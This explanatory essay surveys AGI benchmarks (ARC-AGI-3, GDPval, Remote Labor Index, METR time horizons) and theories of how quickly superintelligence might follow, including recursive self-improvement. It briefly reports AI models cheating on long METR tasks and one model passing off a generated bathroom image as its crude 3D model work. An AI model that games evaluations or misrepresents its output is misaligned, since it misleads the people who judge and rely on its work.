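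Burnell and colleagues also point out that if a model can search the web during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. But companies sell models together with tools and software, often without disclosing how the parts work, so results for the model alone would be of little use in judging the product. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system and giving people the same tools. They admit that this can make a model seem more intelligent merely because someone has built better software around it.

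### ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large that effect can be. The test, the third in the series that began with François Chollet's puzzles, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to win. The games require almost no outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

Earlier in 2026, the best models could barely play the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize found that the models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

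In September Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. It cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard setup.

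The two scores slightly understate the effect of the setup because they come from different reasoning settings. With reasoning set to "high" in both setups, Astra scored 54.8 percent in the standard one and 99.9 percent in the alternative. Across reasoning settings, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the standard setup, but only from 96.7 to 99.9 percent in the alternative. Keeping its earlier reasoning evidently helped Astra more than additional reasoning did.

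Which score compares more fairly with people depends on the question being asked. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because that setup treats every company's models alike, and it expects a future AGI to be able to win with it. But human players remembered their reasoning between moves, so the setup that preserves the model's reasoning seems closer to their conditions. People also had no notepad, while even the standard setup in effect gives the model one. In a third setup, Astra could run code. For one maze game, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

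The scores also depend on how many actions a player needs, which is close to Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficient learning. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who finished it, which is fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to win the games.

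OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This claim applies only to the benchmark. ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was an AGI, and it had warned when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike much of life, the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect.

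The result would add little to a model's AGI Score. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to infer unstated rules from feedback, which is much of what ARC-AGI-3 requires. But adaptation is worth only one point out of 100. If Astra had closed every gap that GPT-5 had in on-the-spot reasoning, its total would have risen by three points.

### Humanity's First Exam

A model that can solve a problem may not solve it reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variations. Each had stumped at least one of a handful of earlier models, and at least three out of four people had answered the original correctly.

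The Google researchers ran each question six times on 18 models. From the results, they calculated how often a model would succeed on a single try and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. The last column below shows what the second rate would be if every try had the same independent chance of failing.

| Model | One try | 16 out of 16 | 16 out of 16 if risk were uniform |
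|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on single tries but 29 points apart when they have to be right every time. About four points of Opus's shortfall came from refusing to answer harmless questions. Some of the widening is unavoidable, since one mistake in 16 fails the whole group. Every model did better than the prediction in the last column because its failures were concentrated on certain questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

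The stricter figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to let an AI process invoices unsupervised, but it does not show that people are more reliable. Four people answered each original question once and were right 90.8 percent of the time, below the single-try score of any of the four larger models in the table. Kelly and colleagues did not ask the same people to answer repeatedly or to try the variations. If people made mistakes independently at that rate, they would get 16 out of 16 only about a fifth of the time. People's actual consistency is unknown, so the exam can be used to rank models against each other but not to determine whether they have reached human reliability.

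People and models also did poorly on different questions. Among the broad categories, people did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and procedures, while models did the reverse. People often made mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another, made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. More reasoning did little to reduce these mistakes. Reducing the reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its score by 42 points on mathematics and procedures but by only three on vision.

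### Contamination, validity and learning over months

This mismatch raises a doubt about giving models any test that was developed on people. A short test can reveal a lot about a person because psychologists have checked how scores on it relate to other abilities and to performance in life. A child who understands calculus can almost certainly count the keys on a ring, but with a model, researchers have to check. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variations, so a wrong answer often did not mean that the model lacked the underlying ability. By the same logic, a right answer may not mean that the model has the other abilities that usually go with it in people.

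Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how weakness in a faculty affects an AI's work in the real world. Until they do, "median in memory" describes an AI's results on a set of memory tests, which may or may not predict how well it would do as a receptionist.

Contamination is a more familiar problem. A model that has seen the answers to a test during training can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues accuse some AI companies of inflating their results in this way, and suggest rewording questions to detect it. Kelly and colleagues found a similar problem in 8 percent of wrong answers, where a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked a detail they had changed. They keep about 80 percent of their questions private, which prevents models from memorizing the answers, but a developer could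 still train a model on thousands of similar questions. Such practice might produce a real skill, but probably a narrower one than the one the test is named for.

None of these tests measures learning over months. Humanity's First Exam consists of separate questions. In ARC-AGI-3, a model learns the rules of a game but doesn't need them afterwards. The AGI Score covers memory of a conversation from yesterday or a film from last weekend, but an accountant or a nurse takes much longer than that to learn the job. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, notes that Astra's learning "dies with the run" and that current models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months as a colleague would. Forrester still counts Astra as an early form of AGI, because its own definition requires only some ability to learn.

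Adam Khoja, who worked on the AGI Score with Hendrycks, is optimistic about closing this gap. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he gave even odds that a system would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, which would require at least half marks for memory storage. *Continual Learning*, a critique of such forecasts, objects that there is no trend to extend when GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero. Two zeros are indeed poor evidence for any date, although reasoning also rose from zero with GPT-4 to seven points with GPT-5.

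Testing for this kind of learning would take a long time. At the rate OpenAI was replacing its main model in early 2026, a six-month trial of how well a model learns a job would still be running when that model's third successor came out.

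## Tests based on paid work

Under the economic definition of AGI, an AI has reached human level when it can do the work that people do for pay, whatever its scores on cognitive tests. Employers apply the same standard when they hire people: they seldom measure working memory, but they want to know whether someone can do the job.

Nils Nilsson proposed this standard in 2005 and called it the employment test. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, describes it as more demanding than requiring a robot to enroll at a university and earn a degree. In his lecture slides, Nilsson listed meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, programmer and roofer's helper as sample jobs.

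Today's tests leave out physical work such as cleaning and roofing. They also use single tasks or projects instead of whole jobs, because a job can last for years. OpenAI's charter keeps Nilsson's broad standard by referring to "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't specify a test.

### GDPval

OpenAI later built a test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), that comes close to the company's own definition of AGI. It covers 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output. People in these occupations earn $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the test's 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list and find the relevant international standards online. A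 task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. The blinding is imperfect because Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 percent of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties.

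So an AI was outperforming experienced professionals on GDPval about seven months before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. But the test covers only work that fits into a single set of instructions. The model gets all the information it needs, gives one answer and never has to ask a client for clarification. Performance fell when Patwardhan and colleagues withheld some of the context.

The judges also agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, so some of the score reflects their personal taste. A general instruction to check formatting and avoid wordiness, and improvements to the surrounding software, together raised GPT-5's results by about five points without any change to the model.

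### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance projects are closer to whole jobs, because a client pays for a finished product. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 of them, mostly collected from people who had done the work through the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, though half the projects took less than 12 hours.

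The AI gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether that work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94 percent of the time, perhaps because it is easier to agree that a floor plan is unusable than to agree on which of two decent reports is better.

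The best system completed 2.5 percent of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. The record was about 4 percent in February 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro had 74 percent on GDPval. Claude Fable 5 raised the index record to 15.8 percent in July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

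Part of the rise came from giving the models more time, software and feedback. The early tests gave them one hour per project and little relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticized drafts as a demanding client would. Better models mattered too. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with similar tools, though it also had a larger budget.

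The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent, while the human evaluators had given it 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To detect the mismatch, a judge had to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI systems are still weak at operating the software needed to do that.

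The index covers a narrower range of work than its name implies. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to people and work that evaluators could not easily inspect on a screen, such as the server side of a website. The remaining projects lean heavily toward design and video, so a model could do badly on them and still do bookkeeping well.

### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) designed *Agents' Last Exam* to cover more occupations and dispense with human judges. More than 250 professionals contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks, and the resulting 1,490 tasks span 55 fields. The AI works on a computer with the software a professional would use. One task is to cut a running cheetah out of one video and place it convincingly in a race in another.

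The AI's work is compared with the expert's own finished work or with a list of requirements based on it. Programs do most of the checking. They often apply a pass-or-fail condition first, such as requiring that a cutting tool's path not collide with anything, and give no credit to work that fails it. These checks are repeatable, but the survey *Work Agents* (2026) notes that they show only whether the work meets the requirements they cover.

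In June 2026 the best combination of model and software, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, got full marks on 24 percent of the public tasks. It passed 38 percent of the easiest group and none of the hardest, where no system passed more than one task in 38. With partial credit, its average score on the easiest group was 65 percent. The same combination had scored 82 percent on Terminal-Bench, an established test of work done by typing commands.

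Sun and colleagues classified failures by Claude Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Because it lacked specialized knowledge, the model tended to write a quick script instead of using the proper software. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the jump on the Remote Labor Index suggests that newer models would do considerably better.

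### How to fit a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete rather than what share of tasks it can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, on which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

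1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has to rely on estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. On this scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to 16.
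4. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is where it crosses 80.

One way to write the curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the 50 percent horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.
- b is the steepness, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

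Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of h / 4^(1/b). Suppose two models both have a 50 percent horizon of eight hours, but b is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Their 80 percent horizons are then four hours and 30 minutes. An employer who can cheaply check the work and throw away failures might value the models about equally. One who needs the work to be right the first time could give the second model, which has the flatter curve, only very short jobs. At 99 percent reliability, the formula gives 48 minutes for the first model and three seconds for the second. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

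Real models show a similar contrast. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons as about 55 minutes at 50 percent and 20 minutes at 80 percent. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at about 14.5 hours at 50 percent and one hour at 80 percent. It later lowered the 50 percent figure to about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Between the two models, the 50 percent horizon therefore grew about thirteenfold, while the 80 percent horizon only tripled. METR had changed its set of tasks in between. It also considers the long-run trends at the two levels very similar, so Opus 4.6 may be unusual.

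A model can succeed reliably on some tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon and fail reliably on others. GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length evidently made many of them easy or hard.

### What the horizons leave out

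Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Metavert cites a doubling time of about 129 days for the period after 2023. The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that even an enlarged set had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. As of October 2026, METR's public table lacked the latest frontier models.

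Cheating is another problem on long tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The margins of error are also wide. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly more capable.

The tasks are also easier to specify than most paid work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them all. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, works best on such tasks. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire who knows nothing about the project, not by an experienced colleague. The agents it tested did worse on messier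 tasks, and worse again when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

Task length does not always predict whether a model will succeed. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Models could produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. If the formula were applied to these results, b would be close to zero or slightly negative, and the horizon would have no useful meaning. An eight-hour horizon in software therefore does not imply that a model can do a day's work in architecture.

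### The Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made in December 2024 on ten tasks they proposed. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. People do many of the tasks for a living, but the ten are not a representative sample of work.

| Level | Tasks |
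|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow the plot of a new film; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

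The bet is still open, and a panel of judges will decide it. They may count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it, provided it would take roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

The evidence for the video game task is strong. Astra had a near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. The mathematical task also looks within reach. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the conversion of the famously long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But the bet requires success on all 20 papers, which come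 from different areas, so it tests reliability more than one impressive case does.

It is more doubtful that AI can reliably write bug-free code. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a change is good enough to add to a real open-source program, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored only 49.1 percent, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

An AI that did everything except the books, the screenplays and the discoveries would succeed at seven tasks. To reach eight, it would have to match the best people in literature, film or science. Science seems the most likely, since Anthropic also reports that its new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. But the bet allows little or no human involvement, and the judges would have to decide whether such results are "paradigm-shifting".

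### Work outside the tests

Programmers already delegate much of their work to AI, so their experience suggests what high scores on these tests would mean for other occupations. Brand and Burnham expect other professionals to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, handing them to AI and checking the results. They do not think high scores would show that AI can replace whole jobs.

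Some programmers report large gains. An engineer at the software company Vercel told Anthropic that his team had spent weeks on some projects with other models, then finished them and got them approved in a few days with Claude Fable 5.2. As Franzen points out, Anthropic selected that testimonial for the model's launch, so it may not be typical.

Checking AI's work could also limit the gains. If AI writes code in minutes but a reviewer still needs an hour to check it, the firm's output depends on how many reviewers it has.

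The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) found only modest differences in employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the most and least exposed occupations had diverged noticeably. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* found that AI-related projects on Upwork, the source of most Remote Labor Index projects, have larger budgets and involve more hours. Some clients are evidently buying more human work along with AI.

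### Weak systems or slow firms

The gap between test scores and economic effects has two obvious explanations. Either the systems cannot yet do the whole job, or they can but firms have not reorganized to use them. In the first case the systems have not met the economic standard for AGI, while in the second they have met it and the effects are delayed.

To check the first explanation, researchers can remove the obstacles that firms create and see whether the AI still fails. Epoch AI did this with its own work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to staff. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65 percent, but did not meet the standard. In November,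 for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested their successors, which also fell short.

The Remote Labor Index supports the same conclusion. The AI works directly from the client's brief, with no manager or regulator involved, yet the best model still fails on most projects, so slow adoption by firms cannot explain the failures. In a fuller test, a model would do a job for several months with the same access to files and colleagues as a new hire, and evaluators would count how often someone had to step in.

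If slow adaptation is the main cause, output should keep rising for months or years after a firm adopts a model, even if the firm never upgrades it. New companies that organize their work around AI should also outperform older ones using the same model. In software, researchers could measure how long finished changes wait for review and how often they are rejected. Longer waits with a steady rejection rate would suggest that the firm's review process is the bottleneck, while a rising rejection rate would suggest a problem with the AI's work.

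Limited demand for new software could be a third cause. A firm that hired twice as many human programmers might not release twice as much software either. Studies of AI should therefore compare firms that adopt it with firms that expand their programming staff. If releases lag behind coding activity by a similar amount in both, the lag is not evidence for or against AI having reached human level.

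## Theory: how quickly superhuman ability might follow

The best AI systems still fail at much paid work, so nobody has yet seen a machine go from matching people to far surpassing them at all kinds of tasks. Estimates of how long that would take rest on theory, mostly arguments about what an intelligent machine could do and mathematical models of research. The timing matters to the race because rivals would have far less time to catch up with whoever reaches AGI first if the change took a few months rather than twenty years.

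### Good's argument

The classic argument for a rapid rise comes from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

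The argument needs four premises:

1. People can build a machine that surpasses every individual at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing intelligent machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can design a successor better than itself, which can do the same, and so on many times.
4. The improvements do not shrink or slow down so quickly that the process stalls.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies the repetition. Good's short argument also gives no reason to think the improvements would keep coming fairly quickly.

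Another gap in the argument is that the comparison is with "any man", whereas thousands of people design a modern AI system, and they depend on chip factories and data centers that employ many thousands more. A machine could outdo each of these people and still design worse systems than all of them together.

When a product helps its own designers, the effect on progress depends on how strong the feedback is and how long it lasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, an early office photocopier. It technically started a feedback loop in photocopier research, presumably because the engineers who develop photocopiers also copy documents, but the loop ended almost at once.

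### Starting and stopping the clock

Good's argument begins with a machine already far beyond human level. For the race, the question is how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence, which depends on where the two thresholds are set. Genewein and colleagues set the first at the median person and the second at a system that outdoes a group of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. If the group has 20,000 members, an artificial superintelligence would have to outdo 200,000 years of expert work in a single year.

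A system that performed at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, would fall between these two thresholds. Genewein and colleagues accept that it would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. They also consider a stricter standard, under which a system is superintelligent once help from a large group of people would no longer improve its results.

Suppose AI outperforms every mathematician in 2027, matches the median person on most tasks in 2029, matches the leading experts in nearly every field in 2031, and outperforms whole research fields in 2037. Takeoff lasts two years if measured from the median person to the leading experts, eight years if measured from the median person to whole fields, and six years if measured from the leading experts to whole fields.

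In this history AI is also superhuman at mathematics two years before it is AGI. A jagged system can become superhuman at some skills before it reaches human level at others, and it counts as AGI only when the last skills reach human level. If those skills are hard to automate, AGI will arrive late and already be far above people in most other respects, so the remaining distance to superintelligence may be short. Takeoff could then look fast only because AGI, its starting point, came late.

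### Routes beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near human level, because computers have advantages that grow as hardware improves. A digital system can read several books in seconds, and more computing power lets it think faster and hold more in working memory. It can move to a better computer. Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can share new experience directly. People have to explain what they know in words, which is slow and loses much of the detail.

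These advantages do not guarantee better ideas. Genewein and colleagues mention the counterargument that slow communication is partly useful to humans, because it forces them to form simple, abstract models of the world. A machine that can take in everything may have less need to form such models.

They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all operate at once.

| Route | How it could lead beyond AGI | Main doubt |
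|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models with more data and computing power keep improving | Returns may diminish, and money, energy and data may run short |
| New methods | A different design learns from less data or uses less energy | Nobody can predict when such a design will appear |
| Groups of AIs | Specialized systems divide up problems that none could solve alone | Researchers understand little about how abilities emerge in groups |
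| Recursive self-improvement | Each system speeds up work on the next | The gains could explode, fade out or do anything in between |

A system can improve itself without rewriting its own code. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by learning from games against itself, while its basic design stayed the same. Groups of AIs could also improve by specializing, if they used the time they saved to support more specialists.

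Scaling is the easiest of these routes to estimate because its past growth is on record. Even if individual systems stopped improving at human level, their owners could still run more of them.

### A hundred million copies

Effective compute has three sources of growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms get 3 times as much out of the same computation. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

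Suppose a company can run a thousand copies of its first human-level system and uses all of this tenfold yearly growth to run more. It would have 10,000 copies after one year, a million after three, and 100 million after five. The number of human researchers grows far more slowly. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The company could increase its number of artificial researchers 18-fold in about 15 months.

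Differences in the growth rate compound over five years. If investment stopped growing, the number of copies would grow 4.5-fold a year, and the company would end up with fewer than two million. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of about 25-fold yearly growth in the AI population would give it almost ten billion. The company would also use its computing power for other things, such as serving customers, running experiments and training larger models that cost more to run.

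The starting figure of a thousand is just as uncertain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many expert-level researchers OpenAI could run on its existing computers. The paper's authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would do the daily work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

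This assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models. If it cost ten thousand times as much, OpenAI could run only 2,000 of them at first. A company might therefore have an enormous workforce on the day it reached AGI, or it might have to wait years for one.

A hundred million copies of an AI system are not necessarily equivalent to a single, more intelligent system. They have the same knowledge and blind spots, so if one copy misses the flaw in a proof, the others may well miss it too. They can review a million contracts at once, but they gain much less on a problem in which every step depends on the one before. Someone also has to recognize the best idea among millions of suggestions, which may take as much ability as having the idea.

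Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organizations to working in parallel and combining different specialties. Copies of one model can clearly work in parallel, but whether giving them different instructions provides enough variety is an open question. Similarly, Chan and colleagues note that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

Running many copies of a system helps most where answers are easy to check. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular proof, and these chances were independent, at least one of 100 million copies would almost certainly find it. A computer could check their attempts and discard the failures. But identical systems tend to fail in the same way, so their chances would not be fully independent. Many problems in science and business also have no automatic check.

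A large group could still meet the standard of Genewein and colleagues, who allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than today's, would be a step change from AGI to superintelligence. The argument is weaker if "human-level" means the median person. A hundred million people with no training in physics would not outdo the world's physicists, although an AI that was average overall might already know more physics than most of them. Copying an expert would help a company much more than copying an average adult.

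### The feedback model

The copies could also do research on the software they run on. Chan and colleagues model this feedback with an equation that economists use for ordinary technological progress:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is software efficiency. In the simplest version, it measures how much AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips.
- dA/dt is how fast A increases.
- E is the size of the research workforce.
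- λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. Doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ.
- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that a fixed workforce can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

Once AI does all of the research, a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E and dividing both sides by A gives:

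growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If they are equal, it stays steady, and if λ is smaller, it slows down.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, then after one doubling of efficiency the larger workforce multiplies the speed of research by 1.74, while harder problems divide it by 1.52. The growth rate therefore rises by about 15 percent, and the next doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last. The table shows this case (λ−β = 0.2) and three others, with a first doubling of six months in each.

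| λ−β | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% | 16 days | 24 months |
| 0.2 | 87% | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 100% | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.3 | 123% | 39 months | 182 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take less than three years if λ−β is 0.2, but more than fifteen if it is −0.3. The first doubling takes six months in both cases, so an observer could not use it to tell which case applied.

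The sign of λ−β also determines whether a leader's advantage grows, holds steady or shrinks. If a rival follows exactly the same path four months behind, roughly the average lag of open models in early 2026, the leader's software is at first about 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's. Once the leader has completed ten doublings, that ratio is 4.4 if λ−β is 0.2, still 1.6 if λ−β is zero, and only 1.07 if λ−β is −0.3. A four-month lead could therefore become decisive or almost worthless. A rival that copied the leader's methods would do better in every case.

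### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually report the ratio of λ to β, called r. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues rely on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which estimates r from the history of three areas of AI research. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. But for two of the areas, the range with a 90 percent chance of containing the true value extends well below 1, so the data are also compatible with progress that fades.

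The averages of the central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Chan and colleagues combine this difference with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, a figure based on recent progress in training efficiency. They calculate that progress would become more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at the current pace would then take about five weeks.

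An average λ of 1.40 is somewhat doubtful, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, λ−β would be about 0.28. Ten doublings, the first taking six months, would then take 29 months instead of 24, so growth would still accelerate, but less sharply.

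The measurements are also rough. Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighboring fields. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they studied, and some software advances depend on it. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. A company that had to improve its software without adding chips might therefore get lower returns than those estimated from historical data.

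Correcting other omissions would raise the estimate. Most studies leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, which could undervalue rare ability. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the evidence for accelerating returns is suggestive but highly uncertain, and that targeted experiments would be the best way to settle the question. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that software feedback would accelerate progress, which seems fair given such weak data.

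### Rounds of improvement

When λ−β stays above zero, efficiency in the equation eventually becomes infinite, after about 46 months in the 0.2 case. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and he gives one reason the equation must fail. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds, because developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one.

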